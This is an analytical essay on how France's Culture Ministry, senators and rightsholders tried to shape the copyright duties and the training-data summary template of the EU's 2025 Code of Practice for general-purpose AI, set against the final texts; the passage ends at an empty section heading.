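# The French Culture Ministry and the copyright rules in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

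## The legal duties and the French template proposal of December 2024

The French Ministry of Culture wanted the European Union to impose strict copyright duties on the makers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and to make them publish a detailed account of the works they train on. A voluntary Code of Practice with a chapter on copyright came out in July 2025, along with a compulsory form for the account, which the European Commission describes as giving an overview of the data. The culture minister, Rachida Dati, said the Code "fully incorporates French positions on copyright", according to *Regulation on artificial intelligence* (2025) from CEPIC, the picture agencies' association. But a large coalition of authors, performers, publishers and producers found the measures insufficient, according to *Cultural sectors dissatisfied with the implementation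 of the EU AI Act* (2025) from ADAGP, a French society that manages visual artists' rights.

### The exception, the two duties and the two instruments

A developer who trains a model first copies works in bulk, often with crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically). Under EU law, that copying needs the rightsholders' permission unless an exception covers it. The relevant exception, in the Copyright Directive of 2019, is for text and data mining, which means any automated analysis of digital text and data that yields information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 of the directive allows research organisations and cultural heritage institutions to mine works for scientific research. Article 4 allows anyone to mine a work for any purpose, including commercial ones, if they have lawful access to it and the rightsholder has not reserved that right "in an appropriate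 manner, such as machine-readable means". This reservation, known as the opt-out, lets rightsholders refuse permission or ask for money.

Sacem, which represents most composers and music publishers in France, opted out for its repertoire on 12 October 2023, according to Wolters Kluwer's *AI data mining*. There is less agreement on what counts as machine-readable. Many websites use robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages they may visit. *Report Task Force on the implementation of the European regulation* (Bensamoun, Ferreira and Pascal, 2024) points out that the file works by location, so it does little for a song that somebody else has uploaded elsewhere, and that some crawlers ignore it. In September 2024 the Hamburg District Court, in a photographer's suit against the dataset maker LAION, was inclined to accept an opt-out written in ordinary prose, though it decided for LAION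 under the research exception. Some rightsholders deny that Article 4 covers AI training at all. They argue that the legislators had in mind the extraction of meaning from works, whereas a generative model also exploits the form of those works.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence of June 2024, still builds on the exception. Article 53(1)(c) requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the directive. Article 53(1)(d) requires the provider to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". Both duties cover models trained outside the EU and open-source models, which are exempt from some of the Act's other requirements. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the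 market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A provider that neglects these duties breaks the AI Act but does not thereby infringe copyright, and a summary that fully complies with the Act may still list pirated books.

Providers can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must use the template. Under Article 53(4), a provider may rely on the Code to show that it meets its obligations until a harmonised European standard replaces it. A provider that does not sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. Signing does not discharge the obligations, as a fact-finding mission of the French Sénat stressed in 2025, because only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity. Article 53(1)(d) requires the summary to follow the template provided by the AI Office, the Commission department in charge of these rules. A demand included in the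 Code would therefore apply only to its signatories, while a field in the template would apply to every provider in the European market.

### France and the transparency duty, 2023 to mid-2024

The Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, did not mention copyright. In 2023 the European Parliament added a duty to summarise the use of protected works, which the French government disliked. In October 2023 seventy French professional organisations wrote to the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, to ask for a detailed list of the works used and their sources, which was more than Parliament had proposed. They also asked France to stop rallying other member states against the article. CEPIC's *Let's build a world-class AI that respects literary and artistic property rights* (2023) gives the letter in translation.

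The government's public remarks over the next weeks did little to reassure them. Bruno Le Maire, the economy minister, said in London on 2 November that Europe should encourage AI before putting obstacles in its way. On 17 November, President Macron called for regulation that was controlled and not punitive. The Sénat's mission later linked this preference for light regulation to Mistral AI, a young French developer of AI models that looked especially promising. Meanwhile, the culture minister, Rima Abdul Malak, had set up a mission on AI and copyright within the government's advisory committee, a step that the French Coalition for Cultural Diversity's *European regulation on artificial intelligence* welcomed as encouraging. In the Sénat's account, public statements made the economy and culture ministries seem opposed until they announced on 24 November that they were working on a common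 position.

It is harder to tell how far the culture ministry resisted. The trade newsletter Electron Libre claimed in *France continues its offensive against copyright protection* that Abdul Malak evaded the subject in her last speech as minister because she did not herself support the transparency duty. Creators did not feel defended. At a Senate hearing on 20 December, after the EU's negotiators had agreed to keep both copyright duties, Pascal Rogard of SACD, the society of dramatic authors and composers, accused France of building coalitions in Brussels with countries hostile to copyright. He said the aim was a blocking minority, a group of states large enough to stop the text in the Council.

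The government's position did not change immediately when Dati took over in January 2024. CEPIC's *Safeguarding Copyright in the Age of AI* (2024) reports that on 29 January seventy-one organisations, still fearing a blocking minority, wrote to the new prime minister, Gabriel Attal. According to *AI Act* (2024), a post by the public-domain campaign group Communia that drew on reporting in *Le Monde*, French officials by then objected that a public summary would expose the business secrets of companies like Mistral. They wanted a third party to collect rightsholders' requests and pass them to the developers. France did not get this, but it did not block the Act, which the member states approved unanimously on 2 February (ADAGP, 2024).

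The state had previously resisted publication of the summary, but under Dati it began to ask how detailed the summary should be. In March the Collectif de la création et des industries culturelles (2024), an alliance of sectors from publishing to games, thanked the minister for her marked commitment. In April, as the Ministère de la Culture announced, Dati had the Higher Council for Literary and Artistic Property (CSPLA), which advises the minister on copyright, set up two missions. One was on the scope of the transparency duty, and the other was on how rightsholders could enforce their rights and get paid. Suspicion of the economy ministry persisted. In May the deputy Sophie Blanc, in *Protéger le droit d'auteur face à l'intelligence artificielle (IA)*, a written question to Le Maire, relayed SACD's complaint that he wanted both to avoid regulating AI and to weaken copyright. The question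 lapsed without an answer when the parliamentary term ended in June.

### What the CSPLA's experts argued

The first mission went to Alexandra Bensamoun, a law professor who had sat on the government's AI commission, with Lionel Ferreira of the Council of State as rapporteur and the applied mathematician Frédéric Pascal in support. Their task in the commissioning letter of 12 April 2024 was to assess the duty's scope and list, by cultural sector, the information that rightsholders need. The letter's instructions did not include a French template, but Bensamoun and colleagues describe the task as including one "that can be used on behalf of France at the European level". They worked from April to November, took contributions from Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and dozens of rightsholders' bodies, and presented the result to the CSPLA on 9 December. They considered only copyright, under existing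 law, and left out personal data, competition and bias.

Bensamoun and colleagues argue first that the compliance policy and the summary form a single transparency obligation. They say that the summary makes explicit what the policy implies, and that nobody can judge a list of sources without knowing how the provider dealt with opt-outs. They therefore want the template to cover which protocols the crawlers recognise and what the provider did to check datasets obtained from others. This is persuasive as a practical point but less convincing as a reading of the Act. They concede that Article 53(1)(c) requires a provider to have a policy, not to publish one. They also cite recital 108, in the Act's explanatory preamble, as treating the two as one obligation, but it refers to "the obligations" in the plural, and recital 104 names them separately. A better argument is that these are the only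 two duties in Article 53(1) from which open-source models are not exempt, which suggests that the legislators at least thought of them together.

The report became known for its second claim, that public disclosure should cover the ingredients of a model but not the recipe. The ingredients are the sources from which the provider collected content. The recipe is the filtering of that content, its tokenisation (cutting text into the small units that a model processes) and the conversion of those units into numbers. On this view, the disclosure is a "summary" only because it omits the recipe, and the list of sources has to be complete. Bensamoun and colleagues cite the legislators' choice of "content" over "data" in support, taking "content" to cover sources broadly and "data" to mean material already filtered and structured.

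The argument rests on the summary's stated purpose, which is to help copyright holders and others exercise and enforce their rights. The Court of Justice of the EU regularly insists that a provision must have practical effect, so "sufficiently detailed" must therefore mean detailed enough for rightsholders to find out whether a developer may have used their works. At present they can hardly do so. The task force saw evidence that when rightsholders suspect unauthorised use, providers ask them to name the works and the places from which the provider supposedly took them. Even if the summary has to be a list with billions of lines, companies that build models with billions of parameters can produce one, and collecting societies are learning to search such lists.

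The recipe metaphor was already in use in January 2024, when a French government source told *Le Monde* of a fear for companies' "recettes de fabrication" (manufacturing recipes). Communia replied that the Act required only the ingredients, as on a bottle of Coca-Cola. For Communia, the ingredients were the main datasets plus a narrative about the rest, while the CSPLA's experts included individual web addresses. The metaphor explains what kind of thing a provider should disclose but not in how much detail, which was the point on which the parties disagreed.

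### The template

The experts proposed that the level of detail depend on legal risk. For open content, meaning works in the public domain or under a free licence that permits this use, providers would give general information. For everything else, they would give the method of collection, its legal basis, the URLs with their dates, and unique identifiers where they exist. If a dataset mixes the two, or the provider cannot tell them apart, the stricter rules would apply to the whole dataset. In practice, this would cover almost any broad crawl of the web. The French original, *Rapport de mission relative à la mise en œuvre du règlement européen* (Bensamoun, Ferreira and Pascal, 2024), sets out the form as follows.

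| Part of the form | What the provider would publish |
|---|---|
| General information | A contact point; whether this is an update; whether the model builds on an earlier one, with a link to that model's summary; whether agreements cover any of the content, and in which sector |
| Open content from the web | Datasets, method of harvesting, domain names, size and type of data |
| Open content from third parties | Datasets, with a link where possible |
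| Other content from the web | Dated datasets; method of harvesting; steps taken to respect opt-outs and exclude pirate sites; every URL with its date of collection; size and type of data |
| Other content from third parties | Dated datasets; steps taken to comply with EU law, including the legal basis of collection; a description |
| Users' prompts | Whether the provider may store them and train on them; how it deals with protected material in them |
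| Synthetic data made from human data | Dated datasets and the models that generated them; steps taken to reduce the risk of infringement |

Notes under the form list further questions that the AI Office could add. For example, a provider could have to state which types of identifier a third-party dataset contains (such as ISBNs for books) and what percentage of items have one, and list the dataset's contents if no link to it is available. The provider could also have to describe how it remedies its unauthorised use of protected content.

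The form does not fully match the guidelines. Bensamoun and colleagues want identifiers for open content too where they are available, but the form has no column for them. The guidelines are also unclear about how much detail providers must give on licensed content. They first group works under contract with open content, as needing little detail, and treat the names of contracting partners as trade secrets, so a provider need only disclose that agreements exist. (The form makes an exception for partners that are public bodies.) A few lines later, they list databases whose owners have authorised their use among the sources that need the most detail, because they may contain pirated material.

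### Recital 107 and the trade secrets objection

Whether the AI Office had to accept any of this depends largely on recital 107, the legislators' only explanation of "sufficiently detailed". Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but create no duties of their own. This one calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and that takes due account of trade secrets. It gives the example of "listing the main data collections or sets that went into training the model" and adding a narrative explanation of the other sources. Under the recital, the template should be simple and effective and let the provider supply the summary in narrative form.

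Bensamoun and colleagues build on the first part, and their executive summary quotes "comprehensive in its scope" without the "generally" that precedes it. They respond that the example, a list of the main collections with some prose about the rest, is only an example. That is true, but it still shows roughly how much detail the legislators had in mind, which is far less than billions of dated URLs. They rely on the sentence about the narrative form for the idea that the template should be simple, but they don't discuss the narrative form itself.

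The minimal reading also has a problem, because a provider that named only Common Crawl, an archive of pages collected from across the web, would tell a novelist nothing useful. Such a summary would follow the example but defeat its purpose. The recital therefore probably permits a list of URLs without obliging the AI Office to demand one. In the body of the report, the experts sometimes claim only this (in one heading, that the text "does not exclude" listing protected content), but the executive summary calls domain names and dated URLs essential. The Sénat's mission endorsed the experts' reading without reservation. Its members learned in Brussels, however, that the Commission took "summary" in its ordinary sense, which in its view ruled out exhaustiveness, partly to avoid handicapping a young European industry.

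Trade secrets are a separate difficulty, because EU law protects information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The experts mainly argue that a list of URLs reveals nothing about a company's method, since it shows only what a crawler gathered before any filtering. They add that a company which trains on Common Crawl can hardly call its sources secret. This settles the easy cases, but the legal definition also covers information that is not generally known "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components". A list of public addresses can qualify on that ground if the skill lay in choosing them. AI companies made a similar argument to the senators, saying that knowledge of the data is itself valuable to a competitor.

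As a fallback, the experts can point to the trade secrets directive, which allows EU rules to compel disclosure in the public interest. In September 2024, an advocate general at the Court of Justice also argued that trade secrecy could not cancel a person's right under data protection law to understand an automated credit decision. But it is disputed whether Article 53(1)(d) is a rule that compels such disclosure, and under recital 107 trade secrets are to be taken into account. The experts have a stronger argument in French law, under which a company cannot invoke trade secrecy against courts and authorities exercising their powers. However, this helps investigators, not members of the public who have only the summary.

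The proposed summary would overstate what a provider had used, because it could list a URL whose content the provider later filtered out. Bensamoun and colleagues therefore propose letting rightsholders either get details from the contact point under a confidentiality agreement or complain to the AI Office, which would require the provider to prove that it had not used the work. They doubt that the Office could handle complaints from 27 countries and suggest delegating some to national authorities.

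The text of the Act only partly supports the second route. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information, but none of the articles the experts rely on puts the burden of proof on the provider. Under Recital 108, the AI Office is also to monitor the two duties without "a work-by-work assessment of the training data". The experts apply this restriction only to a first, formal check and allow a full examination after a complaint, but the recital does not make that distinction.

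### From Paris to Brussels

The report represents only its authors' views, as its title page states, and the Ministère de la Culture did not adopt the template as its own. But the ministry wrote on its website that the template could inform the French authorities' positions at European level. It also published the report in English, which suggests that it was meant for readers outside France too. A stronger sign that France would use the CSPLA's work at European level came from the economy ministry, which had been on the other side of the 2023 quarrel. Thomas Courbe headed its enterprise directorate and represented France on the board where member states coordinate the application of the AI Act. In June 2024 he had told *Le Monde* that the CSPLA's proposals would "inform our positions at the European level". In February 2025 the legal weekly La Semaine juridique (2025), introducing an interview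 with Bensamoun, reported that the work had gone forward to the European level.

No published French submission is known to reproduce the template, so it remains uncertain how much of it, especially the dated URLs, French officials urged the Commission to adopt. They had little time to do so. A first draft of the Code had appeared on 14 November 2024, and a week later the Commission told the working group on copyright to expect the AI Office's own draft template in January.

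## Drafts, ministers and rightsholders, November 2024 to June 2025

The Commission had independent experts write the Code, and two law professors, Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, led the work on the copyright chapter. The first draft dealt only with the duty to have a compliance policy, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has been released* (2024). The AI Office was preparing the template for the summary separately. The second draft followed on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025.

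### From "ensure" to "reasonable efforts"

The Sénat's mission compared the three versions on the points that mattered most to rightsholders, and the table follows its comparison (Evren, Darcos and Ouzoulias, 2025, *Rapport d'information*).

| Signatories' commitment on | 14 November 2024 | 19 December 2024 | 11 March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful access when crawling | Ensure that they have lawful access to protected content | Make reasonable and proportionate efforts to ensure it | Not circumvent technical barriers; make reasonable efforts to exclude piracy sites |
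| Opt-outs when crawling | Identify and comply with them | As a minimum, use crawlers that follow robots.txt | Use crawlers that follow robots.txt; make best efforts to comply with other suitable protocols |
| Datasets from third parties | Carry out reasonable copyright checks before signing a contract | Make reasonable and proportionate efforts to get assurances that the supplier complies with EU copyright law | Make reasonable efforts to find out whether the supplier's crawlers followed robots.txt |

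A provider that commits to "ensure" something promises a result. If its crawler copies a novel from a pirate site, it has broken that commitment, however careful it was. With "reasonable efforts", the provider promises to do what could be expected of a careful company in its position. From the second draft on, a start-up could also do less than a large developer.

Under the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025), a signatory would try to keep its crawlers away from domains that a European court or public authority had recognised as piracy sites. An EU website would link to the official lists. A signatory that copied a novel from an unlisted site would have kept this commitment but might still have infringed copyright, because the text and data mining exception requires lawful access and the draft's recitals left copyright law untouched.

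Evren and colleagues see a growing bias towards the technology companies from one version to the next. This is clearest for third-party datasets. In November the provider already had to take only reasonable care, but the check it had to make was later narrowed from the copyright position in general to whether the supplier had followed robots.txt. Reading the supplier's website could be enough, and signatories did not commit to act if they found that the supplier had not followed it. Communia's *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI* (2025) criticised the drafters for confining the opt-out commitments to content crawled from the web. The commitment to exclude piracy sites had the same limit, so it would not have covered a developer who downloaded a ready-made collection of pirated books.

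The senators' verdict is less convincing on lawful access. The ban on bypassing paywalls and similar barriers required more than "reasonable efforts", and Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* suggested it might be an improvement on the duty it replaced. It is easier for a provider to check whether its crawler bypassed a paywall than whether every page it copied was online lawfully.

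From December, the drafts firmly committed developers to following opt-outs in robots.txt. The third draft added a commitment to make best efforts to respect other machine-readable opt-outs, such as metadata attached to a file, which could in principle protect a song wherever somebody uploads it. But these signals counted only if they came from a cross-industry standard, or if rightsholders used them widely and they had been generally agreed in talks that included AI providers. Developers would therefore have had a say in which opt-outs they must look for, although the Copyright Directive requires only that an opt-out be made in an appropriate manner.

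The third draft also required providers to tell the public less. Providers had previously committed to publish a summary of their copyright policy, but the third draft only encouraged them to, as Communia (2025) pointed out. Signatories would take "reasonable measures" to let affected rightsholders find out about their crawlers and how they handled opt-outs. They would also have to accept complaints from rightsholders, but the draft did not specify what they must do if a complaint was justified.

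There is a practical case for the softer wording. Nobody has a register of who owns every text and picture on the web, so a developer that promised to ensure lawful access to billions of pages could not know whether it was keeping the promise. The third draft explicitly did not require signatories to assess third-party data work by work. The drafters also had to consider what developers would accept, since the Code was voluntary and would achieve little if the large companies refused to sign. Commission officials told Evren and colleagues that the Code could not solve every problem, and that they hoped it would help create a market for data. They also wanted lighter constraints for the sake of European industry, as they did for the summary.

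### The thresholds in the interim template

The AI Office presented its first ideas for the template on 17 January 2025, according to Jones Day's *European Commission's AI Code of Practice and Training Data Summary Template* (2025). Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model* (2025) reported that participants in the Code's working group had until 31 January to comment. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers, right holders see approach to EU training data template* (2025) described the outline they saw as having three parts: general information about the types of content, a list of data sources, and an account of processing practices such as respect for opt-outs. The last part partly met the CSPLA experts' wish for the summary to cover opt-outs.

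The list of sources was much shorter than the one the experts had proposed. Providers would disclose only the top 10% of internet domains and the datasets that made up over 5% of the training data, according to *Creative & cultural sectors signal profound concerns* (2025) from Creativity Works!, a coalition of publishers, producers, broadcasters and sports leagues. A Sénat committee later described the 5% as a minimum sample of the third-party datasets that are not publicly accessible. The coalition's reading is more likely, because *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template* (2025), which Open Future wrote with the Mozilla Foundation, also treats the 5% as a minimum size for a dataset.

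Open Future, which works on open access to knowledge and data, pointed out that a provider could avoid such a threshold by dividing its data. It could split Common Crawl into many smaller datasets, one for each language or national web domain. For example, a dataset that made up 30% of the training data would have to appear in the summary, but not if the provider split it into seven equal parts of just over 4% each. Without a complete list of datasets, nobody outside the company could notice. Open Future added that text takes up less space than video, so a summary based on a single threshold would tend to leave out books and articles but include films. It wanted a list of all the datasets, or at least much lower thresholds.

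Creativity Works! made the same point about splitting and cited Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers had used for training. It argued that nobody would have detected this use with such thresholds in force. The 10% limit on domains is a problem mainly for small rightsholders. A few large sites may well supply most of the text in a crawl, so the top tenth of domains could describe the data quite well and still leave out most of the people whose work is in it.

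The thresholds nevertheless had some basis in recital 107, which gives the example of listing the main data collections and describing the other sources in a narrative explanation. They also left developers more room to protect their trade secrets. A size threshold fits the ordinary meaning of "summary", but it is hard to defend if the summary is meant to help rightsholders enforce their rights, because an author's claim does not depend on the size of the dataset that contained the book.

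### The campaign against the third draft

On 28 March 2025, thirty-seven European and international organisations of authors, performers, journalists, publishers and producers declared that they could not support the third draft. They said they would rather have no code than one so deeply flawed. SNEP, which represents the larger French record companies, published the statement in French as *Déclaration conjointe des titulaires de droit sur le 3eme projet de code*. UPFI, which represents the independent labels, also published it in French.

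The signatories objected to "reasonable efforts", to the weaker checks on third-party data, to the short list of piracy sites and to a complaints procedure without consequences. They argued that the Code should require providers to get permission in advance and should make clear that the duties apply wherever a company trains its model. They also wanted a template that rightsholders could use to enforce their rights, and warned against abusing trade secrecy to hide infringements. They were wrong to claim that providers would no longer have to reveal anything about how they respected opt-outs, because the draft still contained the commitment to take reasonable measures to inform affected rightsholders. They were also wrong to say that the draft recognised no opt-out method except robots.txt, though its conditions on other methods were strict.

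The rightsholders' preference for no Code at all was understandable, because the duties in the AI Act would apply from August either way, and a provider that had signed a weak Code could cite it as evidence of compliance. Without a Code, however, the Commission could have laid down its own rules, which rightsholders might not have liked any better. Some rightsholders told Evren and colleagues that they would prefer a Code without a copyright chapter, which the senators considered incompatible with the Act. Szczepanski (2025), in *IA Act*, reported from Paris that the cultural sector thought the draft would make lawsuits inevitable.

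The French Coalition for Cultural Diversity complained that the drafters had turned strict obligations into promises of best efforts. It cited the imitations of Studio Ghibli's films that OpenAI's users were then producing as a sign of what the Commission risked encouraging. It also called on the French authorities to act "forcefully and clearly" in the European discussions, which suggests it had not yet seen them do so.

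The Spanish government was more visible. On 30 April its culture minister, Ernest Urtasun, wrote to the European commissioners for technology, Henna Virkkunen, and culture, Glenn Micallef. He asked for an urgent revision of the Code, citing the right to intellectual property in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. La Moncloa's *Urtasun urges the European Commission to revise the Artificial Intelligence Code* (2025) quotes his argument that if the Code required only reasonable efforts, "complying with the requirements would become voluntary". This exaggerated the legal effect, since the directive would bind providers whatever the Code contained. But rightsholders seldom know what a company has copied, so a lower standard in the Code could still have made infringements harder to pursue.

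### The culture ministers' debate of 13 May 2025

Portugal, Spain and Italy then put the matter on the agenda of the EU's culture ministers. Creators' organisations welcomed this in an open letter, according to Creatives Unite's *Portugal, Spain and Italy to address artist copyright protection in AI*. In their note of 7 May, the Council of the EU's *The value of the Culture and creative sectors* (2025), the three governments wrote that AI affects the survival of the cultural industries and that member states should monitor the Code together. They added that the use of protected works needs legal certainty and "total transparency", and that the Code must be consistent with existing EU law.

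The governments' specific demands come under the third point: prior authorisation by rightsholders, clear contractual models and "absolute transparency" about training data, with compulsory identifiers in the summaries, such as ISBNs for books and ISRCs for recordings.

The demand for prior authorisation is difficult to reconcile with the directive, which the note also invokes. Under the directive's opt-out system, developers may use a work unless the rightsholder has opted out, whereas prior authorisation would require them to get permission first. The note conflates the two by describing authorisation as "including" the possibility of opting out. The Code could not have introduced a prior authorisation requirement, because it only helps providers to comply with existing law. Most governments had not wanted to change that law a few months earlier. In replies that Communia analysed, they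 largely preferred to wait to see whether the AI Act's transparency rules would strengthen rightsholders' position.

Compulsory identifiers were a more realistic demand, because the AI Office could have added a field for them to the template. They would have helped book publishers and record companies most, since most photographs and news articles have no number comparable to an ISBN. Even a novel often comes without its ISBN when it is copied from a web page. The CSPLA's experts had asked for identifiers where they exist and dated URLs for other works, but the three governments did not ask for URLs.

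The accounts of the meeting differ on France's role. The Council of the EU's *Education, Youth, Culture and Sports Council, 12-13 May 2025* (2025) attributes the item to Spain and Portugal, supported by Italy, and lists a separate French item on the success of Europe's model for funding and regulating cinema. The corrected version of the Council's *Draft Minutes* (2025), dated 10 June, lists Hungary, Italy, Portugal and Spain as providing the information, "orally supported by France". A Council agenda for a lower-level meeting (Council of the EU, 2025) also lists Spain and Portugal, but not France, as presenting on the implementation of the AI Act.

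The French Ministry of Culture's press release gives France a larger part. It credits Portugal with starting the debate, but describes the French, Hungarian, Italian and Portuguese representatives as speaking jointly. It names eleven states that expressed general support: Slovenia, Denmark, Lithuania, Latvia, Germany, Spain, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Cyprus and Croatia. The minutes list Spain as an author of the paper, while the release lists it only as a supporter. Both accounts may be accurate if the minutes record who submitted the paper and the release records who spoke together. Even so, France joined an initiative that others had prepared.

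The four speakers and eleven supporters made up fifteen governments, a majority of the member states. Bertuzzi (2025) gives the same number in *Call to safeguard copyright in AI development backed by most EU countries*. He reported that they criticised the copyright protections in the Code and that Spain went further, urging a revision of the Copyright Directive. Ministers did not vote on the item, which came under "other business", and the Council only took note of it.

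The note had changed by then. The final version, 8188/2/25 REV 2, had Hungary as a fourth author, and its title referred to transparency under the AI Act and no longer mentioned the Code of Practice. The French press release repeats most of the first version in translation, including the demands for prior authorisation and compulsory identifiers, but it refers only to "transparency", without "total" or "absolute". It is unclear whether the wording was softened in the revision of the note or by the ministry.

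The press release is the best evidence of what Dati's ministry wanted from the Code before it was final, because no public letter from her comparable to Urtasun's has come to light, nor any speech about the drafts. It contains no criticism of "reasonable efforts", the reliance on robots.txt or the thresholds in the template. Apart from identifiers and prior authorisation, its requests are mostly ones that few governments would oppose, such as legal certainty and a Code consistent with EU law.

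Bertuzzi expected the culture ministries to clash with the economy ministries. The first note called for close coordination with the AI Act's board of member states, where France's representative came from the economy ministry, which had opposed the culture ministry in 2023. By July 2025, however, the two ministries were jointly running talks between AI developers and rightsholders.

### The Sénat's demands

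The most detailed French criticism of the drafts came from parliament. The day after the ministers met, the French Senate's European affairs committee adopted the *Avis politique relatif au code de bonnes pratiques en matière d'intelligence artificielle* (2025), an opinion addressed to the Commission. The senators urged the Commission not to endorse any code that fell short of the AI Act, and not to give in to blackmail from providers over whether they would sign. They also rejected "reasonable efforts" as the standard for checking that data complied with copyright and for preventing a model from memorising protected works.

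They rejected the template's 10% and 5% figures and any lighter treatment for small companies, for which they found no basis in the Act. They complained that the AI Office had shown the parties only fragments of the template. They wanted the summary to list at least the URLs consulted and the dates of collection. Such a list was the core of the CSPLA experts' proposal, and the ministry's press release had not mentioned it.

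Parts of the opinion are legally weak. The senators claimed that trade secrecy does not protect data at all, which the legal definition does not support. They also described the directive's exception for scientific research as subject to the opt-out, which applies only to the general exception in Article 4. They recommended replacing robots.txt with TDMRep, a protocol for reserving text and data mining rights, arguing that robots.txt does not technically prevent anyone from training on a work. TDMRep does not prevent this either, since a crawler has to choose to respect it, but it is better suited to the purpose because a publisher can use it to refuse mining specifically.

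The opinion did not bind the Commission, which replied on 18 August, two weeks after the duties took effect (European Commission, 2025). The Commission had planned to finish the Code in May (*Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*), and the template was due by the end of June. Neither text was published on time. When Evren and colleagues completed their report on 9 July, they were still expecting a fourth version of the Code and had no date for it.

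## The final Code and template of July 2025 measured against the French demands

The final version of the Code came out on 10 July 2025, and the template followed on 24 July. The phrase "reasonable efforts", which rightsholders and senators had attacked most, no longer appeared in the copyright chapter. However, the drafters had deleted the commitment to check third-party datasets, and the template required neither the addresses of individual web pages nor identifiers such as ISBNs.

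### The copyright chapter and its signatories

In the chapter published by the European Commission, signatories commit to a copyright policy that covers all their general-purpose models on the EU market. They must describe the policy in a single document. Freshfields, in *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, expects this to be awkward for companies with many versions of a model. As in the third draft, the chapter only encourages signatories to publish a summary of the policy.

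When they crawl the web, signatories may not bypass paywalls or other technical barriers. They must also exclude piracy sites, whereas the third draft asked only for reasonable efforts to do so. But this duty covers only the few sites that a court or public authority in the EU or the European Economic Area has already recognised as infringing copyright "persistently and repeatedly" and on a commercial scale. Culture Action Europe's *Final AI Code of Practice published* objects that this wording makes non-commercial piracy sound acceptable. Delay may matter more in practice, because a pirate site can often change its address faster than a court can rule on it. The measure's stated aim is also more modest in the final text, which says it is meant to "help ensure" that signatories copy only lawfully accessible works, while the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*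 (2025) said "to ensure".

The final Code kept the commitment to follow opt-outs in robots.txt. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Office Publishes Third Draft* (2025) pointed out that the third draft required only best efforts for other protocols. Signatories must now identify and comply with them, but the conditions that a protocol must meet are much the same as before, so the firmer duty will have little effect until one meets them. Signatories must also publish information about their crawlers and let rightsholders subscribe to updates. The chapter only encourages signatories that also run a search engine to ensure that opting out of AI training does not harm a site's indexing, so a publisher that depends on search traffic may hesitate to opt out.

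Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code* counts five measures, one fewer than before. The drafters dropped the commitment to make reasonable efforts to find out whether a dataset's supplier had followed robots.txt. They replaced this weak check only with a sentence saying that copyright law still applies to content crawled by third parties. The general policy should in principle cover such data, but a signatory can download a ready-made collection of books without having specifically promised to ask where they came from.

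Signatories must also take "appropriate and proportionate" technical measures to stop their models from reproducing protected training content unlawfully. The senators had wanted a firm standard for preventing models from memorising works, but this commitment covers only what a model generates. Signatories must also forbid infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn users against such uses in the documentation.

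Signatories must name a contact for rightsholders and, in an improvement on the third draft, act on complaints diligently and within a reasonable time. But a complaint must be precise and substantiated, and it can only concern a breach of the Code. Even if a complaint succeeds, the copyright chapter does not oblige the signatory to delete the work or pay for it.

Most of the large Western developers signed. In September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 21 names, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the copyright duty. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The European Commission had told the French National Assembly in October 2025 that 27 large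 AI companies had signed, and it is unclear why the later list is shorter. One argument for the drafts' softer wording had been that developers might otherwise refuse to sign. The companies signed a Code with firmer wording, which weakens that argument, but the Code also no longer asked them to check third-party data.

### The template

The form in the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) begins with general information. The provider gives its contact details, the models covered, any earlier model they build on, the types of content and the main languages. It gives the amount of each type only within broad ranges, and the middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The provider then lists its sources.

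| Source | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Free public datasets | Name and link for each "large" dataset; a general description of the others |
| Datasets licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has such licences, and for which types of content (text, image, audio, video) |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if they are publicly known; otherwise a general description |
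| Content it crawled | Names, purposes and behaviour of the crawlers; months of collection; a description of the sites; the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Users' data | Whether it trained on prompts or on data from its other services, and which services |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it |
| Other sources, such as material it scanned itself | A description in prose |

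In the last part of the form, on data processing, the provider states whether it has signed the Code, describes how it respected opt-outs before and during collection, and outlines how it removes illegal content.

The Commission responded to some of the criticism of its January outline. A public dataset is now "large" if it makes up more than 3% of the public datasets used for the same type of content, instead of 5% of the training data. Datasets of books are therefore no longer measured against datasets of films. The template also bars providers from splitting a dataset to avoid reporting it. Even so, no more than 33 datasets of each type can count as large.

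The final template kept the 10% limit on domains. It also kept the lighter treatment of small companies, which the senators had opposed. Small and medium-sized providers list 5% of the domains they crawl or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large company that crawled ten million domains would have to name a million of them, while a start-up would have to name a thousand.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) explains these choices. Details of specific works would go beyond the "summary" that the Act requires. Licensed data needs little explanation because the rightsholders are parties to the agreements. The notice adds that providers can keep their mix of sources secret to protect how they curate their data.

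This closely follows the example in recital 107. It is less clear why the Commission required domain names but left URLs voluntary. The notice describes the list of domains as a "summarised narrative form", but a file with a million entries is not really a narrative. Having accepted such a file, the Commission could not easily object to the form of a longer one containing URLs. Its case against requiring URLs therefore depends on trade secrets and the ordinary meaning of "summary".

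### The demands and the results

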